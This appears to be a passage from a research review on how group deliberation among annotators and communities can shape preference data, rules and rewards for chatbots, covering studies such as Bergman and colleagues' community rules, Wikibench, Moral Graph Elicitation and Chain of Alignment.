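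*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separated missing information from disagreement. Annotators rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments in a way that recorded how unsure each person was. The researchers supplied more context where individuals were unsure. Where individuals were sure but disagreed, annotators deliberated and the researchers turned the results into guidelines. In the most ambiguous tenth of cases, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for word pairs and 25.7 per cent for comments. In the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 per cent for word pairs but only 11.2 per cent for comments. Giving context for every item increased disagreement by 2 to 4 per cent.

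The fullest test of discussion itself comes from Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Some judged whether a product review was sarcastic, and others whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The place task came with official definitions, and 25 of its 40 sentences had known answers. Workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed item under pseudonyms in two rounds of text chat. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable".

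Discussion made individual workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. The researchers also tested about 50 other workers who reconsidered their labels without discussing them. About half saw how the others in their group had voted, and the rest saw nothing new. Neither group improved detectably. This suggests that discussion helped because workers exchanged arguments, not because they took a second look or learned that others disagreed, although the comparison groups were small.

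Back-and-forth discussion also seems to help more than reading a single counterargument. In *Cicero* (2018), workers trained to write good justifications discussed a difficult language task in real time. Their accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 in an earlier system where each worker saw one argument and could not reply. The discussions cost more, and the training may explain part of the gain.

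These results are about questions with a right answer, but most disputes over a chatbot's conduct don't have one. For those disputes, Schaekermann and colleagues' findings on which disagreements discussion could not settle are more informative. The odds of agreement were almost 90 per cent lower in groups whose members all attributed the dispute to personal taste than in groups where nobody did. They were more than 75 per cent lower where everyone attributed it to differing definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. Workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a question subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

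The payment scheme also favoured agreement. Workers expected a 50-cent bonus if everyone in their group reached the correct answer, and the researchers ultimately paid it to every group that agreed on a label. Even so, in groups that began two against one, the majority's label was no more likely to prevail than not. The researchers took this as a sign that discussion had not simply made people conform. But the cases where the majority did not prevail include unresolved disagreements, so dissenters did not win half the time.

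For preference data, the "irresolvable" option may be as useful as the gain in accuracy. A split vote among people working alone could mean that some of them missed a detail, that they understood the task differently, or that they want different things. If the split survives a discussion, the first two explanations become less likely. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a labelling procedure that records these lasting disagreements. Annotators worked alone, then reviewed the majority's labels and flagged those they disputed. Whoever had flagged an item explained why, and the group discussed it. They usually agreed, but if they didn't, they could record "No consensus". A separate label, "Cannot say", was for items that everyone agreed were impossible to judge without more context.

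Discussion can also lead raters to propose different labels, which someone rating alone on a fixed form cannot do. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelling anti-autistic speech first favoured separate labels for anti-autistic speech and for ableist speech, meaning speech hostile to disabled people in general. After working through examples together, they proposed a simpler set of labels, partly because the same remark can harm several communities.

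Annotators who labelled online comments for *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) likewise said that hearing how colleagues approached the task refined their understanding of the labels. Their agreement was higher than that of crowd workers who had labelled a similar dataset without feedback. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the annotators also had continuing guidance from the project's leader. Higher agreement also isn't necessarily an improvement, since it could come from people learning what their colleagues expect rather than from a clear shared definition.

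### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Discussion can make a group's preferences easier to combine even if nobody adopts anyone else's favourite option. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot could refuse to discuss it, hedge by giving general information with a warning, or answer directly. Three annotators rank these options from best to worst:

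- Ana: refuse, hedge, answer
- Ben: hedge, answer, refuse
- Cleo: answer, refuse, hedge

Ana and Cleo both prefer refusing to hedging. Ana and Ben both prefer hedging to answering. Ben and Cleo both prefer answering to refusing. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the developer picks, two of the three people prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century.

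Cleo's ranking causes the circle. Perhaps Cleo thinks a hedged reply is worse than either a direct answer or a refusal. Suppose Ben explains in discussion that general information would still help the user prepare to talk with a doctor. Cleo still wants a direct answer but now sees hedging as a step towards one, and changes the ranking to answer, hedge, refuse.

| Vote | Before the discussion | After Cleo's change |
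|---|---|---|
| Refuse or hedge | Refuse wins 2–1 | Hedge wins 2–1 |
| Hedge or answer | Hedge wins 2–1 | Hedge wins 2–1 |
| Answer or refuse | Answer wins 2–1 | Answer wins 2–1 |

Hedging now beats both other options, although nobody's first choice has changed. The change would also affect training. Before the discussion, each option wins half of its comparisons, so a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count would score all three the same. Afterwards, hedging wins two thirds of its comparisons and would score highest.

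The three rankings are now single-peaked. This means the options can be placed in a line, here from most cautious to most forthcoming, so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. With an odd number of people, the middle person's favourite beats every other option. The group has reached what political theorists call meta-agreement, where people agree on what the dispute is about but not on what the chatbot should do.

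*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect on real groups. The study used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked three to five options before and after the discussions. The 13 issues included electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one common line. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this share rises from two of the three to all three.

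On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points. The rise averaged 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, but there was none on the three most prominent issues, where people had probably heard the arguments already. Participants were coming to see the choice in similar terms, but their favourite options became, if anything, more varied, since agreement on the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues.

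Part of the rise may have come from people who had no single favourite at first, since a ranking needs one to count as single-peaked. In one Texas poll of 232 people, 149 named a favourite electricity policy before the weekend and 224 did so afterwards. Discussion may have given a preference to people who lacked one, which is not meta-agreement. This cannot explain the largest change, which was on sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. Only ten more people had a favourite afterwards, but the number whose rankings fitted a common line rose from 68 to 106 out of 132.

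There is also fairly good evidence that the weekend's deliberation caused the change. In New Haven, half of the participants discussed the airport before tax revenue, and the other half did the reverse. Each half's rankings on tax revenue became more single-peaked mainly while that half was discussing it. Across the polls, the effect was nearly three times as large among participants who knew more about the issue at the end. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking the issue through and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. We cannot tell from the polls how much of the effect came from participants talking to one another and how much from hearing experts.

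None of these polls concerned chatbots, but by analogy, discussion should help most with requests that people have rarely thought about and least with long-running public controversies. A common line can also leave out a minority's way of seeing the problem. Cleo's original ranking made sense if the issue was candour, meaning that a chatbot should either answer or openly decline. If the group settles on caution as the only dimension, that concern disappears from the data, and the tidier result may hide the loss.

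### Does discussion reveal a preference or create one?

One objection to deliberation is that if preferences depend on the circumstances in which people express them, discussion replaces the influence of a form's wording with the influence of the other participants. Cleo might have changed the ranking because Ben was right, or because Ben was charming.

Defenders of deliberation can accept that it shapes preferences. Nobody has a ready-made opinion on a request they have never seen, so people have to form any considered view at some point. The important question is whether they would stand by it. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the goal as a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe that attitude directly, but it should be more stable than one produced by group pressure.

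A second rating straight after the discussion cannot show this. Schaekermann and colleagues collected their final labels within hours, and Bergman and colleagues collected their second ratings at the end of the session. A better test would have people rate again in private some weeks later. They would rate the same prompts, reworded versions of them, and new prompts that raise the same issue. One comparison group would only rate alone each time, and another would read the arguments from a discussion without taking part. Comparing the readers with the people who took part would show whether talking adds anything beyond the information exchanged.

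If discussion helps people work out what they think, their later ratings should be steadier than those of people who never discussed the prompts, and should stay similar when the wording changes. If discussion changes ratings through social pressure instead, many people should move back towards their first rating after they leave the group.

Stability over time is not enough, because an accidental preference can also last. Wu cites earlier experiments in which a switched choice influenced what people preferred later. The test therefore also needs several groups to discuss the same prompt separately. People who start with similar ratings should end with similar ratings whichever group they join. If their final ratings depend heavily on the group, the group has created much of the preference. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss the same item, so this comparison is feasible.

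Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that retesting raters on 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add only $250 to the cost. They suggest that genuine but unsettled views "may crystallize with deliberation", but they did not test this. Their categories suggest that money for discussion is better spent on replies that some raters find balanced and others find evasive than on greetings, where discussion would add little.

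## How does a community-centred study produce rules for a chatbot?

Bergman and colleagues built their study around debatable chatbot replies. They wanted to know what people with a history of marginalisation regard as harm from a chatbot, and whether rules based on their views would differ from the rules developers write. At the time, developers mostly consulted lawyers and other experts, adapted documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or followed their own instincts.

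The study had four stages. The researchers prepared dialogues, groups discussed them, two of the authors turned the comments into rules, and outside experts checked the rules. The 44 participants all lived in the United States, and each took part as a member of one of four communities: women (12), Latina/o/x people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

### Preparing the dialogues

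For each community, the researchers recruited four experts on harmful online speech, including journalists, academics and civil rights lawyers, and asked them for themes and examples. The themes included describing Latina/o/x people in the US as "illegals" and suggesting that Southeast Asian Americans have poor hygiene.

The researchers then used these themes to prompt Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that had not been through post-training. Each prompt contained two or three sample conversations in which a user steers a chatbot into an inappropriate reply, followed by a line introducing another such conversation on the chosen theme. Chinchilla continued the text, generating both the user's lines and the chatbot's. This is an automated form of red teaming, which means provoking bad behaviour in a system to find its faults.

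Most of the prompts included phrases such as "subtly imply", "veiled" or "pros and cons", because the researchers wanted borderline cases. Chinchilla produced hundreds of dialogues per theme, and the researchers read them in random order until they had at least one that suited each theme. They rejected clearly toxic dialogues, to spare the participants, and clearly harmless ones, because there would be little to discuss. They also shortened some dialogues and toned down others. They picked the scholarship dialogue because they expected people to disagree about it. It is not a real user's conversation or a typical reply from a commercial chatbot.

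Participants had some influence over the later dialogues. Each community had two sessions with different people. In the first, the moderator asked what the themes had missed, and the researchers used the answers when they prepared dialogues for the second.

### From a remark to a rule

Each session lasted 90 minutes and followed a survey that participants completed alone in about half an hour. In a group of six with at least six dialogues to discuss, each person had less than two and a half minutes per dialogue on average, because the introduction and closing conversation also took time. A professional moderator asked for reasons, kept the group on topic and made sure people took turns.

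Two authors then worked separately through their notes and the transcripts. They sorted participants' statements into comments that a reply was appropriate, complaints that it was inappropriate, suggestions for a better reply, and remarks about the session itself. They wrote rules only from the complaints and suggestions. For example, when a participant objected that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", this became the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user."

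The two authors then compared their lists and kept a rule even if only one of them had found it. Finally, they merged similar rules from different sessions, which left 38 rules. For example, the Southeast Asian, Latina/o/x and women's groups had each led to a rule against assuming what the user wants. The merged version forbids the chatbot from assuming anything about the user, including "identity, preferences or intentions", unless the user has stated it.

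The scholarship dialogue gives some idea of what this process keeps and loses. One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it could not judge the user's situation, which Bergman and colleagues cite as an example of the demand for humility. The article's main text does not link this remark to a particular rule, but the merged rule on assumptions fits, since the chatbot had inferred from the user's job that a scholarship was out of reach. The same participant suggested that the chatbot name somebody better placed, which fits a rule about pointing users towards "useful external resources".

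Another participant's worry that the reply might put someone off higher education is harder to find in these rules. A rule against assumptions applies equally to guesses about a user's taste in films, and does not specify that a wrong guess does far more damage when someone is deciding whether they can afford to study.

The rules can also conflict. One requires "specific and practical guidance when asked for advice", but Bergman and colleagues also found rules against unqualified financial, legal or medical advice across the rulesets they studied. A question about a scholarship falls under both. The participant's suggestion resolves the conflict quite well, because the chatbot would admit what it cannot judge and still direct the user to help elsewhere. But someone with only the list of rules would have to work out this answer again. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge such tensions and leave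 the question of which rules take priority to later work.

In the last stage, four experts on identity-based harms each reviewed one community's rules alongside the participants' own words and commented on whether the rules were clear and faithful. A separate review for legal and safety standards did not change the published list. The article does not describe the participants themselves checking whether the rules captured what they meant.

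The procedure could turn one person's complaint, noted by one author, into a rule, but it was much worse at recording disagreement. If one person objected to a reply that five others found acceptable, only the objection could become a rule. Readers therefore cannot tell which of the 38 rules most participants would support. The seven-point ratings might have helped, but the authors wrote the rules from the comments, and the article's main text gives no figures for how the ratings changed. By contrast, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2024) report on Meta's October 2023 forum about chatbot principles gives participants' ratings from before and after deliberation, along with those of a control group.

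*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if people still disagree after an informed discussion, the constitution would record a main wording and one or more minority wordings, with a note of who advanced each one and why. The same body would draft them all, because a minority wording drafted by somebody else is likely to be worse. The disagreement must be about values and must belong to a constituency, not just to individuals. A community that disagreed with the rest of the country could therefore get its own wording, but a single dissenter in a Southeast Asian session could not. The researchers have tested their process only in simulations, to see whether it could withstand bad actors.

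### Comparing the rules with those of developers

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 community rules with developers' published lists of 57 rules for Claude, 23 for Sparrow (an earlier DeepMind research chatbot) and 11 for Meta's Llama 2. Two authors labelled every rule by topic. They started with seven topics and ended with ten, and they settled each disagreement by discussion. A rule could have several labels, so the 38 community rules have 47 labels in total. The table gives each topic's share of the labels on a list, with the number of labels in brackets.

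| Topic | Community rules | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% (10) | 0% (0) | 4% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Helpful | 19% (9) | 5% (4) | 17% (4) | 7% (1) |
| Humble | 13% (6) | 5% (4) | 4% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Considerate | 13% (6) | 16% (13) | 4% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Factual | 11% (5) | 2% (2) | 8% (2) | 7% (1) |
| Harmless | 11% (5) | 30% (25) | 38% (9) | 73% (11) |
| Honest | 11% (5) | 16% (13) | 21% (5) | 0% (0) |
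| Formal | 2% (1) | 4% (3) | 4% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Deferential | 0% (0) | 11% (9) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Rights-respecting | 0% (0) | 11% (9) | 0% (0) | 13% (2) |

The community rules and the developers' lists differ most on impartiality, which is prominent only in the community rules, and harmlessness, which dominates the developers' lists. Participants in every group wanted unbiased answers. One Latina/o/x participant said it would be very strange for a chatbot to bring up gun violence when asked a general question about the United States, although other countries do get this treatment. Participants also wanted evidence and context. In one dialogue, a chatbot blamed the digital divide for the shortage of African Americans in tech. An African American participant called this "partly correct" but pointed out that states do not provide Black schools with the same services.

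The developers' lists also differ widely from one another. Sparrow's list is closer to the community rules than to Llama 2's on harmlessness, and it is also close to the community rules on helpfulness. Only Claude's rules mention catastrophic risks from AI, so omitting that topic doesn't set communities apart from developers in general. The developers' lists also aren't independent, because eleven principles in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the 2023 document that contains Claude's rules, were inspired by Sparrow's.

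Claude's rules also had a narrower purpose. During training, a model used them to pick the more harmless of two answers, so it makes sense that many of them concern harm. In one block of sixteen principles, ten are slightly differently worded instructions to choose a harmless or less harmful response. The model applies one principle at a time, so a topic comes up more often when more principles cover it.

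Harmlessness had a small share even before the community rules were merged to remove repetition. When a rule that came up in all four communities still counted four times, harmlessness made up 8 per cent of the labels and impartiality 18 per cent.

Claude's zero for impartiality depends partly on the labelling. The article's example of an impartial rule forbids prejudice against or preference for people because of their race, ethnicity, culture or religion. One of Claude's principles asks for the response that is "least discriminatory based on language, religion, political or other opinion", among other things. The article must have counted it under another topic, perhaps respect for rights, which included freedom from discrimination. If every Claude principle that mentions racism, discrimination or equal treatment counted as impartial, the share would rise to about 7 per cent, still only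 a third of the community figure. However, none of Claude's principles asked for balance between opposing views.

Developers have since asked for balanced answers too. *Gemini* (2023), Google's account of its model family, describes guidelines that call for multiple perspectives where there is no consensus. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution that it wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics by default. The participants had asked for balanced answers by March 2023, so on this point they were ahead of the developers' lists in the comparison.

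### Differences between the communities

Bergman and colleagues also describe differences in what the communities emphasised, but the numbers are very small because the 99 labels are split among four communities and eight topics. The largest count is 8, for helpfulness in the Southeast Asian groups, compared with 2 in the women's groups. The women's groups have 4 labels for consideration and the Latina/o/x groups have none. In a community with 21 labels, one label changes a topic's share by about five percentage points.

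According to the article, the African American groups emphasized helpfulness and humility more than the other groups did. They have the highest share for humility, with 5 of 27 labels, but the Southeast Asian and Latina/o/x groups both have higher shares for helpfulness.

A chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if all four communities had the same mix of concerns. The test statistic is about 11 with 21 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 96 per cent of the time. The counts are too small for the test to be exact, but they give no reason to think the communities emphasised different topics.

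All four communities also agreed that the chatbot should give accurate information backed by reliable sources, avoid harmful stereotypes, and not express personal opinions.

Some of the remaining rules are more distinctive. Latina/o/x participants objected to the term "illegal aliens" for undocumented immigrants. African American participants did not want a chatbot to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants did not want it to denigrate a group's customs. Women who discussed a dialogue about the wage gap complained that the chatbot's answer overlooked women who cannot have children or choose not to. A developer could easily miss these points, and they are a better argument for consulting each community than the label counts are.

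Even these rules may partly reflect the dialogues participants read. The experts had listed "illegals" as a theme for the Latina/o/x groups, and one prompt called for Chinchilla to suggest that Latinx people may be undocumented. This may help explain why only these groups produced a rule about "illegal aliens". African American participants might have made the same objection if they had read the same dialogues.

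### How far did the dialogues shape the results?

The choice of dialogues also affects the comparison with developers. The researchers had removed the clearly toxic dialogues, so participants had fewer chances to ask that a chatbot avoid toxic speech. They often had reason to ask for fairness, because most of the themes concerned how a chatbot talks about a particular group. Anyone who read these dialogues might have put impartiality above harmlessness.

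The missing topics have a similar explanation. The three dialogues printed in the article are about a scholarship, the digital divide and the wage gap. People who spend 90 minutes on such examples are unlikely to bring up weapons or AI systems that seek power, even if they worry about them. For the same reason, the absence of human rights from the community rules is weak evidence about the participants' values.

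The quality of the replies probably mattered as well. Chinchilla's imaginary chatbot explained the digital divide in two sentences and gave no source, so readers would naturally ask for evidence and context. The same people might have quite different complaints about the chatbots of 2026, which tend to give much longer answers.

The same researchers selected the dialogues, wrote the rules and assigned the topics. They took precautions, such as working separately before comparing notes, and the outside experts checked the rules' wording against the participants' remarks. But the experts were not asked to check the topic labels on which the comparison depends. The researchers may also have drawn on rules they already knew. The community rule against assumptions closely resembles one of Sparrow's, and three of the study's authors had worked on Sparrow. Either participants raised the same concern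 independently or the researchers reused a familiar phrase, and the article does not show which.

Bergman and colleagues suggest the participants stressed impartiality and consideration because others often dismiss what marginalised people know from experience. They present this as conjecture, and the study had no comparison group to support it. A follow-up could show the same dialogues to people from outside the four communities. If those people also asked mainly for impartiality, the dialogues would be the more likely cause. It could also give the original communities dialogues about privacy, medical advice or dangerous requests, to see whether these missing topics appear.

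The study's existing data could also help show what the discussion added. Before each session, the researchers invited participants to explain their ratings in writing. A researcher could derive one set of rules from these written reasons and another from the transcripts, then look for rules that appear only in the transcripts. Without this comparison, we don't know how many of the 38 rules a survey alone would have produced.

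It is also unknown whether the rules would improve a chatbot, because the researchers did not train a model on them. Bergman and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether community rules reduce harm better than developers' rules. They expect some rules to be hard to apply. For example, one rule is that the chatbot should give multiple perspectives on social and political issues, but also make clear when one side has a much stronger factual basis. Two annotators with different backgrounds could accept this rule and still disagree about most of the cases it covers.

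### What later studies changed

No published study appears to have repeated all four stages with new participants, but several have developed parts of the method.

*CALMA* criticises the use of dialogues chosen by researchers and themes defined in advance. In its pilot, students at MIT and professionals from India chatted freely with a model acting as a history tutor. They then labelled the values they saw in its replies and met to discuss which labels mattered most. The students asked about subjects such as the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, while the Indian participants asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Both groups complained of bias, but the students focused mainly on race and cultural framing, and the Indian participants on religion and colonialism.

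Both groups could agree to a short rule that tells a chatbot to be impartial but mean different things by it, and a developer who looked only at the rule would not know. Open-ended tasks, however, are harder for participants. Some early labels in the pilot were "summary", "introduction" and "conclusion", which have nothing to do with values, so the researchers had to improve their training materials.

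In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) cite Bergman and colleagues as an example of a community-centred approach, but their own study produced a test for health chatbots rather than a list of rules. They first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations about the questions people ask and the risks involved. They used these interviews to write instructions for 15 paid data workers, who drew on their own lives to write health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and scored three models' answers.

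These workers supplied the kind of material that came from Chinchilla in the earlier study, so the questions were closer to real use. But they contributed through small paid tasks, not group discussions. Hamna and colleagues also had language models score the answers. The models' scores were very stable but fell within a narrow range, while the workers' scores varied more and were more sensitive to wording and missing information. A developer who relies on a model to check whether a chatbot follows community rules could therefore miss some problems the community would notice.

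Guan, Goeschl and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governance for Youth-Facing LLM Well-being Support*, wrote a test case for each rule. In the Netherlands, 24 young people helped create fictional users in workshops. Researchers then interviewed 14 other people, including young people, parents and youth care workers, about how a chatbot should treat these users. One young person said that they mention kickboxing and school when people ask about their life, but there is more to their day, so a chatbot should always ask "what else". The researchers turned this and similar remarks into a requirement that the chatbot find out what a young person wants help with before it offers guidance.

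In the matching test, a fictional girl called Ashley tells the chatbot that everything has felt harder since she started secondary school. To pass, the chatbot must ask what feels hard, and whether it involves homework, friends or something else. Guan and colleagues also noted where a requirement was still too vague, such as what counts as pressuring a user, and where groups disagreed. Only the young people wanted the chatbot to pass on stories from peers who had been through the same problem, while parents and care workers were more concerned with the subjects it should avoid.

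This evidence comes from individual interviews, so it does not show what a group discussion would add. The rule on assumptions leaves out details of the scholarship dialogue, but a test case could keep many of them. A reply would pass only if the chatbot said it could not judge the user's eligibility, named an office that could, and did not discourage the user from applying.

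## How is the outcome of a discussion turned into training data?

A training algorithm can make little use of a raw transcript. DPO needs pairs of answers with the better one marked, reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and Constitutional AI needs written principles. Researchers can obtain principles by coding transcripts into rules, as Bergman and colleagues did, or by selecting participants' own statements with group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group agrees with a statement. Other projects have tried different formats, each of which keeps a different part of what people said.

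In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which laptop to buy for a daughter starting university and mentions the neighbourhood where the family lives. The chatbot lists only the cheapest models. When a group discusses this reply, one member says, "It should not assume I want the cheap option." The remark contains a verdict on the reply, a reason (the chatbot assumed the user wanted a cheap laptop) and a hint of what a better reply would do.

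### Qualities on which to score an answer

The pilot of *CALMA* with a history tutor produced axes, qualities that answers can have to a greater or lesser degree. Participants first learned the procedure with examples from an unrelated subject, so that the researchers would not suggest values to them. Eleven MIT students and 15 Indian professionals then labelled the tutor's replies, and six of the students and 12 of the professionals joined the discussions.

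Each person came to the discussion with three preferred qualities and a definition of each. The group then agreed on a list of qualities with definitions and ranked them. Afterwards, members individually rated the definitions and gave their own rankings. The individual rankings could show what the discussion changed, but *CALMA* gives no figures for them.

The students ended with six axes, including empathy, reading level and whether the tutor admits what it doesn't know. The Indian group ended with eleven, including whether the tutor challenges a false premise in a question and whether it avoids prescribing a way of thinking. The longer list may not reflect more concerns, since the group lost time to technical problems and two of its axes, specificity and completeness, both require the tutor to cover all key aspects of a subject.

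An axis leaves open which end is better. One of the students' axes, for example, is whether the tutor should give only information relevant to the user's location or add global context. The laptop remark might become an axis called "assumptions about budget". A developer would then know to check for such assumptions, but both someone who likes cheap suggestions and the person who objected to them could endorse that axis. To train a model, the developer would still have to ask people where on the axis an answer should fall. The researchers suggest giving the axis definitions to annotators or a language-model judge, but they did not train a model.

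### Labels that keep the disagreement

Labels on individual items are closer to ordinary preference data. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that lets Wikipedia editors create test data for the AI systems that flag damaging edits. Editors label an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. They can also report low confidence and add a note. The first editor's label also becomes the "primary label", which represents the community's view. Anyone can change it. If an editor's label differs from the primary label, the tool suggests a discussion on a page attached to that edit.

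The tool does not set the primary label by majority vote, because under Wikipedia's norms polling is not a substitute for discussion. It keeps every individual label alongside the primary one, so dissenting judgments stay in the data after the group has decided.

In a one-week trial, 12 editors built a dataset of 757 edits. Two or more people labelled only 57 per cent of these, so many primary labels are one person's opinion. When editors disagree, their confidence reports help to explain why. The edit is probably ambiguous if they are unsure, but they probably have different standards if they are confident. For example, some editors considered one edit damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read and pointed out that the guideline was not strictly mandatory.

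Kuo and colleagues then took 33 edits on which these labels differed from older ones, each assigned by a single editor. Five other editors discussed the edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match the labels from the new tool. This is encouraging, but the new labels also drew on more people. A fairer test of discussion would compare those labels with a majority vote among several editors who had worked alone.

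The trial also showed that a community's judgments can differ from its behaviour. Wikipedia had two AI systems for finding damaging edits. ORES was trained on editors' explicit labels, and Revert-Risk on records of which edits people had undone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ORES scored 0.84 on the new dataset and Revert-Risk scored 0.79. Revert-Risk had done better than ORES when its developers used undone edits as the standard. In one case, an editor repaired vandalism and the vandal undid the repair. Revert-Risk flagged the repair because it resembled edits that people undo.

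Kuo and colleagues used the labels only to evaluate existing systems, but a community could label chatbot replies in the same way. The objector would mark the laptop reply "inappropriate". If everyone else found it helpful, the primary label might be "appropriate", with the objection still on record. Bergman and colleagues' rules could not show such a split. However, the objection would affect training only if the developer used the individual labels. Each label also applies to a single reply, so the developer would need to collect many similar cases to train the model to avoid the same guess when somebody asks about hotels.

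### A map of which values are wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a method meant to record the reasons behind people's verdicts. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans individually, and participants did not talk to each other. The sample was representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried.

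If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. One card on honesty lists doubts about one's own methods and the difference between facts and speculation. Cards leave out purely practical considerations, such as whether a restaurant is open. 97 per cent of participants produced a card, which they could edit.

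GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most participants who judged a move agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

One method finds the best value for a context using PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A. The votes for A over B then also raise D's ranking, even if nobody compared D with B. A value with few direct votes can therefore rank highly if participants judge it wiser than a value with many votes.

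Ranking values by PageRank could help people with uncommon experience. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value, and others in the sample may have shared it, so the result does not show that the method helps minority opinions in general. An arrow between two values also needs a majority, and the researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4 per cent of the total.

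About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair position, and 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because its story was persuasive, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Showing some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction would help test this.

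The study did not train a model on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest looking up the highest-ranked value for each point in a conversation and having annotators or a language model rate how well candidate replies follow it. Another option is to write a reply for each value and treat replies based on wiser values as the preferred ones in preference pairs. Both methods give the trainer much more detail than a one-line principle, but that detail comes from an interview that a language model conducted and summarised.

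### Goals from the public, rules from experts

A person who rates a chatbot's answer is often also predicting its effects. Two people may both want someone in a health crisis to survive but rate a reply differently because they disagree about whether it would help, and one of the ratings may reflect a medical mistake. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) address this by asking the public what a chatbot should achieve and asking experts which rules would achieve it.

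They tried the method on three kinds of mental health conversation, from general information to emergencies. In an online session, about 300 Americans considered examples, wrote down good and bad outcomes and voted on one another's statements. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft goals. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in a live workshop, and about 300 more members of the public voted on the revised goals. A goal passed if it had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group considered.

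The experts then helped write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each goal. The table shows three of the resulting pairs, paraphrased.

| Goal | Matching rule |
|---|---|
| The user understands the issue or diagnosis better | Back up answers with vetted studies or websites |
| The user feels validated and reassured | Point out the user's strengths and positive actions |
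| The user avoids impulsive actions | Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions |

A rule's weight for a goal is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt. Averaging over all the goals gives the rule's overall weight, w. GPT-4o scores how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reward is the weighted average of these scores, s:

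reward = Σ(w × s) / Σw

For the laptop question, the public might support the goal that users don't feel judged by where they live. Retail experts might then propose two rules: offer options at several prices (weight 0.6) and ask about the budget first (weight 0.2). A reply that lists laptops at three price levels but doesn't ask about the budget scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. One that asks about the budget but lists only cheap laptops scores −0.5. This format keeps the purpose of the remark and can score replies the group never saw. But only the experts decide on the rules, and the person who made the remark might dislike a question about money just as much as a cheap recommendation. Users may be better placed than retail experts to predict how a question will make a user feel.

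Public support for each set of goals in the mental health study was between 96 and 98 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for a mental health policy from an earlier project. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from predictions revealed more common ground. It also helped that few people would oppose goals like those in the table, and that the process had already discarded statements without broad support. Some of the disagreement may just have moved to the rules, which the public did not vote on.

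Support was at least 92 per cent in every demographic group considered, including those defined by ethnicity and religion. Checking support within each demographic group could catch objections that group-aware consensus can miss when a community's members are spread across opinion groups. The check works poorly for small communities because few of their members take part. Only 6 per cent of participants were Hispanic, or about 18 people in a session of 300. The check also lets a group block a goal but not add one that other groups reject.

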